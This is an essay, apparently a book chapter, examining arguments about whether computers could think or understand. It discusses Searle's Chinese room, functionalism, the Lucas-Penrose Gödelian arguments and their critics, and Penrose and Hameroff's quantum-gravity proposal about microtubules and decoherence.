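Matching inputs and outputs is a weak basis for strong AI, because very different processes can give the same results. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, mention two standard ways of sorting a list that produce the same sorted list. Bubble sort keeps swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, while merge sort divides the list, sorts the parts and combines them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table of every sensible exchange of a limited length. It could talk as well as a person, but few people would say it understood anything.

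An argument for strong AI therefore has to replace the premise about inputs and outputs with one about what happens between them. The usual choice is functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a pain because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. Chandaria and colleagues compare this with the heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalism, as they call it, is the narrower view that the roles that matter are all roles in processing information. Some functionalists reject it, for instance because they think part of pain's role is its effect on hormones.

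If computational functionalism is true and Ana's simulation is detailed enough to preserve the right organisation, the simulation thinks and understands. The Turing principle gives some reason to expect that much detail, but no reason to believe functionalism, which is a claim about what minds are rather than what computers can do. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Fitz (2025) favours the view that consciousness is a functional property independent of material, but treats it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

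### Searle's objection

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that no program is enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters with those in the rulebook, follows the instructions, and passes out other characters, which Chinese speakers take for sensible answers. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

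In his 1980 paper, Searle also considered a program that simulates the nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain, the kind of program the Turing principle provides. He replaced the rulebook with a system of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, and had the man open and close the valves. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes did. In his view, the simulation reproduces the pattern of the firings but lacks the brain's power to cause mental states.

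Searle argued that giving the program a body doesn't help either. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) recounts his reply to critics who proposed putting the program in a robot with a camera and limbs. He said the camera would only bring in more symbols and the motors would only turn symbols into movement, so the man inside would have no more access to their meaning than before.

Searle compared simulated minds to simulated rainstorms, which don't make anyone wet. But he regarded brains as machines, and Bishop and Nasuto quote him as allowing that other machines could think too if they had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains".

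Searle also argued that the computer is only the latest metaphor for the mind, which people once compared to steam engines and telegraph systems. Deutsch replied in "Creative blocks" that the universality of computation is not a metaphor because it follows from the known laws of physics. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a computer could simulate a brain. But Searle accepted that it could, and universality doesn't settle whether the simulation would have a mind.

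### The functionalist reply

Functionalists often answer that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A functionalist can insist that his head would now contain a second understanding, which he couldn't report in English. Each side finds the other's description incredible, and the thought experiment offers no further way to decide between them.

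Searle's rainstorm comparison is easier to assess. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a simulated calculator really does add 2 and 2, so it is a real calculator, whereas a simulated hurricane is not a real hurricane. A simulation keeps the abstract organisation of a process but not its material, which is enough for a calculator but not for a hurricane. Searle's comparison therefore works only if minds are like hurricanes, which is the point in dispute.

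Bishop and Nasuto would reject the calculator as a neutral example. They argue that computation is a description that observers apply to a physical system, while consciousness belongs to the system itself. Nothing in the adding machine described earlier, for example, determines which function it computes. The machine turned rows of four and five 1s into a row of eight. To someone who knows that each number is written with an extra 1, this means 3 + 4 = 7. Someone who simply counts the 1s would say that the machine turned 4 and 5 into 8, and so computes one less than the sum.

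Some philosophers reply that much about the computation doesn't depend on the reader. Both readers agree that the machine went through the same twelve steps and would have gone through different ones if the tape had been different. Campero and colleagues report that David Chalmers and Piccinini defend accounts of computation based on such causes and mechanisms. If they are right, a functionalist can identify the mind with the pattern of causes and ignore the labels. In any case, the objection doesn't apply to AGI, because a robot that repairs a roof has repaired it whatever anyone takes its internal states to mean.

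Chalmers also has an argument for functionalism that doesn't begin with computers. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip sends the same signals the neuron would have sent in response to the same input. The person, call her Ana, keeps behaving exactly as before, and at the end her brain is made of silicon. If this brain has no experiences, she could have lost them in two ways.

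Ana's experiences might have vanished all at once, when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, but it is hard to believe that a single cell could make the difference between a full mental life and none. If they faded gradually instead, at some stage Ana would look at a ripe tomato, experience only a faint tinge of colour, and sincerely say that she sees bright red. She would be badly wrong about her own experience, even though she is attentive and rational and every part of her brain still does its job. Some patients with brain damage are blind and deny it, but their brains no longer work normally. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

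Searle had considered the same operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and described a third outcome. The patient notices that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers objects that these horrified thoughts would be new, even though the organisation of her brain had not changed. Searle can accept this, since he doesn't think that organisation determines what someone thinks. But it means that replacing the material of a person's brain could change her thoughts completely, even if the brain still did all the same things.

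The replacement argument assumes that a chip can do a neuron's job. If a neuron's behaviour depended on physics that no program can simulate, a digital chip would sometimes send the wrong signal, and Ana's behaviour would change. So this part of the case for functionalism relies on the brain being computable.

A network of chips is also not yet one computer running a program. To get from one to the other, Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny demon, then letting demons take over their neighbours' work until a single demon runs around the skull updating slips of paper. This arrangement closely resembles Searle's man with the rulebook. If no step along the way removes Ana's experiences, the final system has them too, regardless of what the demon understands.

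Functionalism does not require materialism. Chalmers thinks that experience is something beyond the physical facts. But he also holds, as Campero and colleagues note, that the right organisation might be enough for consciousness, because of laws of nature that connect the two.

### Penrose's four positions

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose sorts views about computers and awareness into four positions, labelled A to D. These are useful for seeing who rejects which premise.

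| Position | Can a computer simulate what the brain does? | Would the simulation be aware? | Premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | None |
| B | Yes | No, not merely because it runs the program | Functionalism |
| C | No, although the brain is entirely physical | There is no accurate simulation to ask about | That a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system |
| D | Science cannot explain awareness at all | No program can explain or guarantee awareness | Usually, that the brain simply obeys the laws of physics |

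Searle belongs at B. Bishop and Nasuto mostly belong there too. They tie consciousness to metabolism and self-organisation but leave open whether people could build a conscious artefact. They also suggest that consciousness might have causal power of its own. If that power led people to do things that no program could reproduce, their view would move towards C. Chalmers is close to A, although he isn't a materialist.

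Position D needs the word "usually" because someone could believe that awareness is beyond science but has no effect on behaviour. On that view, physics alone would determine everything Ana says and does, so the argument for AGI would still hold. The argument fails only if a non-physical mind changes what her body does.

The map has no place for Landgrebe and Smith, because Penrose's positions concern what a simulation could do, not whether anyone could write one.

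No test of behaviour could decide between A and B, because on both views the simulation acts just as the person would. Behaviour could distinguish C from both, because C implies that every program will fall short of human abilities somewhere. C is also the only one of the four views on which the mind is physical and the argument for AGI still fails. Penrose holds C, mainly because of his argument from Gödel's theorem.

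## Does Gödel's theorem show that human understanding is not computable?

Penrose expects every program to fall short of human mathematical ability. Campero and colleagues group his argument with the objections about inputs and outputs, because it concerns what a computer can do.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel's two incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, are about formal systems. A formal system has a precise language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a program can check whether a proposed proof follows them. A program that ran forever could therefore print all the system's theorems. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction.

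The theorems hold for any system F that meets two conditions. First, F must contain enough arithmetic. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives the example of a theory of addition alone, which contains too little and can prove or disprove every statement in its own language. Second, F must be consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation. The theorems don't apply to an inconsistent system. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so such a system proves every statement, true or false.

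By the first theorem, F cannot prove a certain true statement of arithmetic, G(F), called its Gödel sentence. Through a numerical code, G(F) amounts to "F does not prove G(F)". If F did prove G(F), it would also prove that this proof exists, because a proof is a finite object that F can check. That would contradict G(F), so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it doesn't prove G(F), which means G(F) is true. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, adds that F might still *disprove* G(F) unless it meets a somewhat stronger condition than consistency. By the second theorem, F cannot prove Con(F), the statement that F is consistent.

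Gödel showed that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can prove that conditional. A machine that runs F can therefore follow the whole argument, and lacks only the premise that F is consistent. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that F is consistent, and most of the dispute is about whether people do know this.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas applied the first theorem to minds in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a fixed stock of operations and starting assumptions, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system S. If S is consistent, the machine never produces G(S). But Lucas argues that he can follow Gödel's proof and see that G(S) is true, so he is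 not that machine.

An engineer could add G(S) to the machine's axioms, but that makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas can repeat his argument. He claimed only that whenever someone names a particular machine as a model of his mind, he can show that it differs from him in at least one respect, not that he is better than all machines put together.

Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, attributes the main objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. To know that G(S) is true, Lucas has to know that S is consistent, and Putnam asked how he could know that. Lucas answers by asking an imagined opponent, the Mechanist, whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent and could also prove that 0 = 1, so it is not a plausible model of a mind. If it can't, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and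 Lucas then knows that its Gödel sentence is true.

The Mechanist tells Lucas that S is consistent but doesn't tell the machine. The machine can already prove that if S is consistent, then G(S) is true, so with the same information it could derive G(S) too. Lucas would say that the extra premise turns it into a different machine. But by that standard the Mechanist's answer has changed Lucas too, and the comparison is fair only if he can see that G(S) is true without being told that S is consistent.

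Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that a system as complex as a human mind might have a Gödel sentence that no one could find. Lucas replies that the Mechanist has to say which machine he means, and that all the world's mathematicians and their computers could then help find its sentence. Knowing that the sentence is true is harder than finding it. As Cheng explains, one program can compute a suitable sentence for every machine. But the sentence is certain to be true only if the machine is consistent, and no program can sort the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones.

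Cheng also discusses a result by Stanisław Krajewski that causes Lucas more trouble. Suppose Lucas followed a fixed program that answered every consistent machine with a sentence that machine can't produce. His answers together would then be inconsistent. To see why, note that some machine M could print exactly those answers. If the answers were consistent, M would be a consistent machine, and Lucas's program would answer it with a sentence M can't produce, which is impossible because M produces all his answers.

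Lucas avoids this by denying that he follows a program. The sequence of ever stronger machines continues into the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting past infinity, and no algorithm can name them all. He says that when the existing names run out, people use ingenuity to invent new ones. That may be so, but his argument then assumes that human ingenuity exceeds every program, which is what he set out to prove.

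People also have limits that look like the machine's. In 1962, C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) extends the point to all human reasoning, which is also incomplete if it is a finite formal system. Lucas and Penrose would deny that it is one, so this describes the mechanist's position without refuting theirs.

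### Penrose's first argument

Penrose made a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), using Turing's result about halting, and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods of the whole mathematical community.

1. Let A be a program that takes two numbers, *q* and *n*, and stops only when it has established that program *q* never stops on input *n*. Suppose A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong when it stops.
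2. Running A on the pair (*n*, *n*) is a computation that depends on one number. So it is the same computation as some program in the numbered list, say program *k*, running on *n*.
3. Now run A on (*k*, *k*). If A stopped, program *k* would never stop on input *k*. But these are the same computation, so A cannot stop.
4. Program *k* therefore never stops on input *k*, and A never establishes this.
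5. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow these steps, and so knows that program *k* never stops on input *k*.
6. So if mathematicians know that A is sound, they can establish something that A can't, and A does not capture all their methods.

Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't use a "knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but doesn't think it threatens AI, because mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

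To rule that out, Penrose also argues that any such algorithm would reduce to axioms and rules of inference. Mathematicians would see that the axioms were true, and they would hardly rely on rules that they found "fundamentally dubious", so they could tell that the whole system was sound.

Chalmers thinks this is one of the least convincing parts of the book. The algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. A mathematical result guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same answers, but the rules could be as complicated as the brain itself. People reliably recognise their friends' faces without being able to inspect and certify the process, and Penrose's argument doesn't show that their mathematical judgement is different.

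Neuroscientists might one day discover which algorithm a mathematician's brain runs. Chalmers replies that they would be using evidence from outside the algorithm. Gödel's theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency with its own resources, but not from learning about its consistency from a brain scanner.

### Feferman's corrections

The logician Solomon Feferman found a series of technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose often states his case in terms of ω-consistency, a stronger condition than ordinary consistency. It excludes any system that proves that some number has a property while also proving that 0 lacks it, 1 lacks it, 2 lacks it, and so on for every number. Feferman calls it a red herring, because the argument needs only ordinary consistency. Penrose also misattributes Gödel's second theorem to the logician J. B. Rosser.

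A more interesting error is Penrose's claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when it gains its own Gödel sentence as an axiom. Feferman gives a counterexample, the system F formed by adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. F is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot refute that axiom. F's Gödel sentence, G(F), is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent. If F is consistent, so is the Peano arithmetic inside it, which contradicts the false axiom. Adding G(F) to F therefore makes the system inconsistent, even though G(F) is true. A consistent person with one false belief about arithmetic could become inconsistent in the same way.

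Feferman didn't think these errors were fatal, since Penrose could correct the logic and keep his main line of argument. He disagreed more deeply with Penrose about how mathematicians come to trust a system. Penrose thinks they grasp what the axioms are about and see that the axioms are true. Feferman pointed out that they can also prove that a system is consistent if another system, which they have better reasons to accept, is consistent. For much of mathematics, this method requires no insight into a realm of infinite sets.

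One can reject Penrose's argument without believing that minds are computers. Feferman thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but said that the argument did nothing to strengthen that view. Martin Davis, the logician who formulated the halting problem, also rejected the argument. He was a convinced mechanist, as *Martin Davis* (2025) recounts.

### Machines that make mistakes

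Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, and Penrose's argument requires a program that is never wrong. Turing saw why this matters long before Lucas or Penrose wrote, saying in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems don't determine how much intelligence a machine may show if it isn't claimed to be infallible. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) traces the criticism of Lucas and Penrose back to Turing's 1950 paper, and identifies a core objection, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

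Lucas grants that people contradict themselves, but he calls these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies". He argues that people who notice a contradiction try to get rid of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert both halves and every other statement too. This is true of a machine that draws every consequence of its beliefs by standard logic, but not of one that uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, or one whose contradiction is so hard to derive that the machine never reaches it.

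Penrose makes a similar distinction between the errors mathematicians occasionally make and can correct, and the results they regard as "unassailably" true. Only the unassailable results have to come from a sound system. The computer scientist Drew McDermott wasn't persuaded. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. If "unassailable" describes whatever competent mathematicians accept after careful checking, it described a mistake for eleven years. Limiting the word to results nobody will ever have to withdraw would exclude such mistakes, but then no one could tell which results qualify.

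Suppose a machine can also correct its mistakes by withdrawing earlier statements, and we count as its theorems only the statements that it asserts at some time and never withdraws afterwards. There may be no program that lists these theorems, because an observer can never be sure that a statement will last. In that case Gödel's original theorem doesn't apply, but *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends it to systems of this kind. If the lasting statements include Peano arithmetic and meet a slightly stronger condition than consistency, they leave out some true statement. For Penrose to use this result to show that human understanding is not computable, however, mathematicians would have to know that everything they *eventually* settle on will be sound, which is even harder to know than that their present methods are.

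Deutsch's account of mathematics in chapter 10 of *The Fabric of Reality* gives a more general reason to reject Penrose's premise. A proof is a physical process, whether it happens in a brain, on paper or in a computer. Confidence in a proof therefore depends on theories about how those objects behave, and those theories could be wrong. Mathematics is about necessary truths, but this doesn't make anyone's knowledge of them certain. On this view, Penrose's argument has no set of unassailable results to start from.

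Deutsch agrees with Penrose that mathematicians don't work by applying one fixed set of rules of inference. He takes Gödel's theorem to mean that no fixed method will ever settle all mathematical questions, so progress will always need creativity, as it does in science. He sees no reason why a program could not be creative in this way. Creativity alone would not answer Penrose, because a program that invents new axioms is still one program. If every axiom it adopted were true, there would be a Gödel sentence it could never prove. Deutsch's reply depends on his further claim that mathematicians, like such a program, can adopt axioms that turn out to be false. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, adopted axioms in which Bertrand Russell later found a contradiction.

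### Penrose's second argument: "suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which many reviewers missed and which Penrose later called the central one. It doesn't require anyone to look at a complicated system and see that it is sound. Chalmers reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, I know that F is sound. I also know that F′ is sound, where F′ is F together with the statement "I am F", since adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound.
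3. I therefore know that G(F′), the Gödel sentence of F′, is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But on the supposition, I am F with the added knowledge that I am F, so I can prove only what F′ can prove.
6. So I both can and can't establish G(F′). This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers notes that the argument shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F, because the second step uses that knowledge. Even this would be a strong result, since it seems to mean that scientists could never discover which program a person runs and tell her.

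He locates the flaw in the claim "I know that I am sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, he adapted a theorem of the logician Martin Löb to show that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself, even if the person is not a computer. Suppose a reasoner can do basic arithmetic, draws simple inferences, and is aware of her own beliefs. She can use arithmetic to construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If she believed G, she would believe that she doesn't believe it. She would also believe that she does, because she is aware of her beliefs. So believing G would make her inconsistent.

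She can work out for herself that if she is consistent, she doesn't believe G, and G is true. If she is also completely certain that she is consistent, she concludes that G is true, and believing G makes her inconsistent.

This reasoning involves no formal system or program. Penrose attributes his contradiction to the supposition that he is F. But his other premises lead to a contradiction without it, so the argument is no reason to reject that supposition in particular. Chalmers recommends giving up the certainty about soundness instead. People can still think it very likely that their mathematics is consistent, and they may well be right.

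### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are diophantine problems that people can never solve, or both. Diophantine problems concern whole-number solutions to equations.

Assume that everything an ideal mathematician could ever know about arithmetic is true. No machine can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else. So if some machine could list exactly the statements the mathematician could know, the list would leave out some truths, and the mathematician could never prove or disprove them.

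Penrose concludes that the first alternative is true and the mind is not a machine. Gödel's argument is just as compatible with the mind being a machine, in which case the second alternative is true and some truths are forever beyond it. Both alternatives could also be true. Gödel believed the first and rejected the second, because he shared Hilbert's confidence that people can solve every mathematical problem. But he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either. Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos, who was cautious even about the disjunction because it is far from obvious what it means for a mind to be a finite machine, or how a machine would represent a mind.

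### Koellner's formal analysis

The logician Peter Koellner tried to make the question precise in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). He takes "the mind cannot be mechanized" to mean that no idealised machine produces the same mathematical output as an idealised human mind. Both are idealised in that they never run out of time or memory.

Cheng explains a set of rules for what such a mind can know. It knows the truths of logic and whatever follows from things it knows. Whatever it knows is true, and it knows that it knows it. These rules, together with arithmetic and a restricted notion of truth, are enough to prove Gödel's disjunction. They also separate three claims that are easy to confuse.

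| Claim | Is it compatible with the rules? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what the mind can know | Yes | William Reinhardt |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to do this | No | William Reinhardt |

So under the rules, an ideal mathematician can be a Turing machine, and can even know that she is one, but she can't know which one. This is close to what Chalmers said the second argument would establish if it worked, and it is much weaker than showing that she isn't a machine.

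The rules let the mind know that whatever it knows is true, and they avoid the contradiction that Chalmers described by restricting the language so that nobody can construct a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, found that Penrose's second argument seems to need more than that language allows, because it uses notions of truth and knowability that apply to every statement, including statements about truth and knowability. With no restriction at all, the argument's premises are inconsistent.

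In the sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) constructed a consistent system, DTK, in which truth and knowability can apply to statements that are themselves about truth and knowability. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument fails there. DTK also can't prove or refute either half of the disjunction, even for statements of arithmetic alone. Koellner suspects that whether the mind can be mechanized may itself be a question that no one can ever settle.

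Logicians don't agree on the best theory of unrestricted truth, so a supporter of Penrose could reject DTK and offer another. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* describes such an attempt. It shows that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way, then presents a theory in which Penrose's general strategy does imply that the mind cannot be mechanized. But the strategy succeeds only because of a pathological feature of the theory, which makes the result hard to believe.

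### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

Lucas and Penrose rely on the idea that a consistent machine cannot establish its own consistency. Artemov (2026) claims in *Provability of Consistency* that it can, and that this undercuts their argument.

Every real proof is finite, so its code is an ordinary whole number. In the sense Hilbert intended, Peano arithmetic is consistent if none of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on codes a proof that 0 = 1. Artemov describes a procedure that takes any number *n* and constructs a proof, within Peano arithmetic, that *n* does not code such a proof. If *n* codes a proof of anything, the procedure measures how complex that proof's statements are, defines truth for statements up to that complexity, and shows that every line is true in this sense. Since 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, it can't be one of the lines. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the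 procedure always works, and Artemov counts this as Peano arithmetic's proof of its own consistency.

He accepts Gödel's second theorem. Peano arithmetic still cannot prove the single sentence "no number codes a proof that 0 = 1". In his view, that sentence is stronger than a statement of consistency, because the axioms also fit structures with extra, infinite "numbers", and the sentence covers those too.

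Lucas could accept all this and keep his argument, because he needs only one true sentence that mathematicians believe and Peano arithmetic can't prove. The sentence "no number codes a proof that 0 = 1" is true of the ordinary numbers, and mathematicians who trust Peano arithmetic believe it. They conclude it from seeing that the procedure works for every *n*, a step that Peano arithmetic can't take.

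Artemov also concedes that Peano arithmetic can verify a useless procedure, which first checks whether *n* codes a proof that 0 = 1 and, if it does, uses the contradiction to derive the required result. To exclude such tricks, he requires an informal mathematical proof as well as the formal one. Lucas could say that this informal judgement is what a mind contributes. Artemov replies that the usual interpretation of Gödel's theorem also depends on an informal judgement, that the single sentence really expresses consistency. That makes his interpretation no worse than the usual one in this respect, but it doesn't show that a machine could make the judgement. The objections from Chalmers and Koellner are more damaging to Penrose and don't require changing the usual view of Gödel's second theorem.

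### What the argument would show if it worked

Even if someone repaired the argument, it would concern an ideal mathematician with unlimited time. A real person produces only a finite amount of mathematics in a lifetime, and, as David Boyer pointed out in 1983, some program could print exactly that. Lucas answered that the question is what a living person *could* do, not what she actually produces. That is a reasonable reply if the aim is to understand the mind. For AGI, though, this difference between people and programs might matter very little in practice, because the argument would show only that each program misses some truth that people can reach, and that truth might be useless for any other intellectual work.

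*Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* (2025) takes from Penrose the conclusion that thought is not computable and extends it to cognition in general, including language. It classes cognition as hypercomputation, which is computation beyond the power of any Turing machine. Its examples include interpreting subtle cues and adapting to them in real time. These tasks are difficult, but that isn't evidence that a program can't do them, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them.

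A successful argument would show that no computation reproduces human understanding, but would leave open whether an artefact could have it. Lucas allowed in his original article that people might one day create "something of silicon with a mind of its own", though this would have to be something other than a Turing machine. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, draws attention to the O-machines that Turing introduced in his 1938 doctoral thesis. An O-machine is a Turing machine with an extra component that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will halt.

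Nobody knows how to build a component that does what no program can. But Penrose attributes the brain's non-computable abilities to quantum processes that physicists don't yet understand. If he is right, brains already use these processes, and engineers who understood them might be able to use them in a machine.

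## Could the brain depend on physics that no computer can simulate?

Suppose that Penrose is right, despite the objections, and no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. He believes that the brain is entirely physical, so he has to conclude that something in it obeys a law no program can simulate. Collins (2001), in *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms*, explains why this law must be new. Current theories of microscopic physics appear to be computable and to underlie all of chemistry and biology. If so, a big enough program could simulate any organism, including a mathematician. If no program can do what the mathematician does, current theories must be missing something non-computable.

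To show that no computer can simulate the brain, Penrose needs a process whose results come from neither calculation nor chance. Chaos and randomness are not enough, because a simulation only has to behave as the brain could have behaved, with the right probabilities.

Collins, a physicist, finds it striking that a claim about how people think should require changes to quantum mechanics. Someone who trusts the physics of atoms and molecules more than the Gödel argument can instead conclude that the argument is wrong. This seems more reasonable, because the physics has passed a great many experimental tests and most logicians who have examined the argument reject it.

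Collins also has a more technical objection. Turing's theorem applies to programs that receive all their input at the start, whereas a working mathematician asks questions along the way. To turn a simulated mathematician into such a program, someone would have to record the answers to her questions and build them in. But this changes the program, and therefore the theorem she has to prove about it, so she might ask different questions. I don't think this is a serious problem for Penrose, since a second program could act as a colleague and answer her questions. Together, the two would form one fixed program that needs no further input.

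### A deterministic universe that no program can predict

Penrose uses tiles to show that a process can be neither random nor computable without contradiction. Prospect magazine reported a talk in which he used them to represent the rules of a hypothetical universe, and he describes such a universe in *Shadows of the Mind*.

His tiles are polyominoes, shapes made of equal squares joined edge to edge, like the pieces in Tetris. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every finite set of these shapes, whether unlimited copies of them can cover an infinite floor without gaps or overlaps. Robert Berger first proved this in 1966 for square tiles whose coloured edges must match, and Solomon Golomb later extended it to polyominoes. *The Domino problem is undecidable on every rhombus subshift* (Hellouin de Menibus, Lutfalla and Noûs, 2023) proves a similar result for rhombus-shaped tiles, including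 the ones in Penrose's own tilings.

Many sets are easy to check. If a set can't cover the floor, there is some finite square it can't cover either, and a program that tries larger and larger squares will eventually find it. If a set can cover the floor in a repeating pattern, a program can find the pattern. The difficulty comes from sets that can cover the floor but never in a repeating pattern, because a program may search for ever without showing that they can cover it.

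A simplified version of Penrose's universe contains only a counter and a lamp. Every finite set of polyominoes has a number. The counter goes up by one at each tick, and the lamp is on if the set with that number can tile the plane and off if it can't. Each state determines the next, so this universe is deterministic. But no program can predict the lamp at every tick, because it would have to solve the tiling problem, which no program can do.

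The example shows that a non-computable law is logically possible, but it gives no reason to think that nature has one. The lamp's rule is unlike any known law because it settles a question about an infinite floor in a single tick. The example also doesn't show that people could predict the lamp. Penrose found a set of three polyominoes that covers the floor only in a non-repeating way, but the theorem doesn't prevent a program from working out that particular set too.

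### Gravity and the collapse of quantum states

Penrose looks for his non-computable process in quantum measurement. Between measurements, a quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which a computer can simulate. But when physicists measure a particle in a superposition of two places, they find it in only one, and standard quantum theory gives only the probability of each result. The change from a superposition to a single result is called the collapse of the quantum state. Physicists disagree about whether collapse is a real event. Penrose thinks that it is, that it happens whether or not anyone is looking, and that gravity causes it.

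Mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once would produce a superposition of two differently curved space-times. Penrose argues that there is no well-defined way to describe the passage of time in such a superposition, which makes it unstable. He estimates that it lasts for about

τ = ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ in gravitational terms. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write this energy as

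E = (*G*/2) ∬ δρ(**r**) δρ(**r′**) / |**r** − **r′**| d³**r** d³**r′**,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and δρ is the density of mass in one arrangement minus the density in the other. The heavier the object, the larger E is and the sooner the superposition collapses. The physicist Lajos Diósi reached essentially the same formula independently, so it carries both names.

For a mirror with a mass of about 10⁻¹² kilograms, the formula gives a lifetime of 2 to 13 thousandths of a second, according to *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021). Nobody has tested this directly. The large molecules that experimenters had put into superposition by 2021 were more than ten billion times lighter than the mirror.

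### The proposal about microtubules

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that such collapses might matter in the brain's microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. He and Penrose developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), in which many tubulins share a single superposition of shapes until it collapses under its own gravity. According to the theory, each collapse is a moment of conscious experience and influences the firing of neurons.

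Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report how much matter this requires. Hameroff and Penrose originally wanted a collapse every 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Since 2014 they have also used a much shorter time, 10⁻⁷ seconds, which takes about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain. A shorter-lived superposition is easier to protect from disturbance, but the formula requires it to involve more matter.

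A quantum computer in the microtubules would not be enough for Penrose's argument, because quantum computers compute the same functions as Turing machines. The non-computable part has to come from the collapse of quantum states. Penrose therefore needs separate evidence that these states survive long enough in the brain, that gravity collapses them, and that the results follow a non-computable rule that the brain uses.

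### How long can a quantum state last in a brain?

Superpositions are fragile. If a passing molecule is deflected differently depending on which state a system is in, the molecule carries away information about that state, and the superposition stops having any observable effect. This is called decoherence, and existing physics explains it.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence would destroy superpositions in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million ions in two places, about 10 nanometres apart. Collisions with other ions and with water would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance, equivalent to about a thousand elementary charges,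 in a superposition of two positions along the tube. The nearest ion outside the tube would destroy that superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system for the purposes of cognition.

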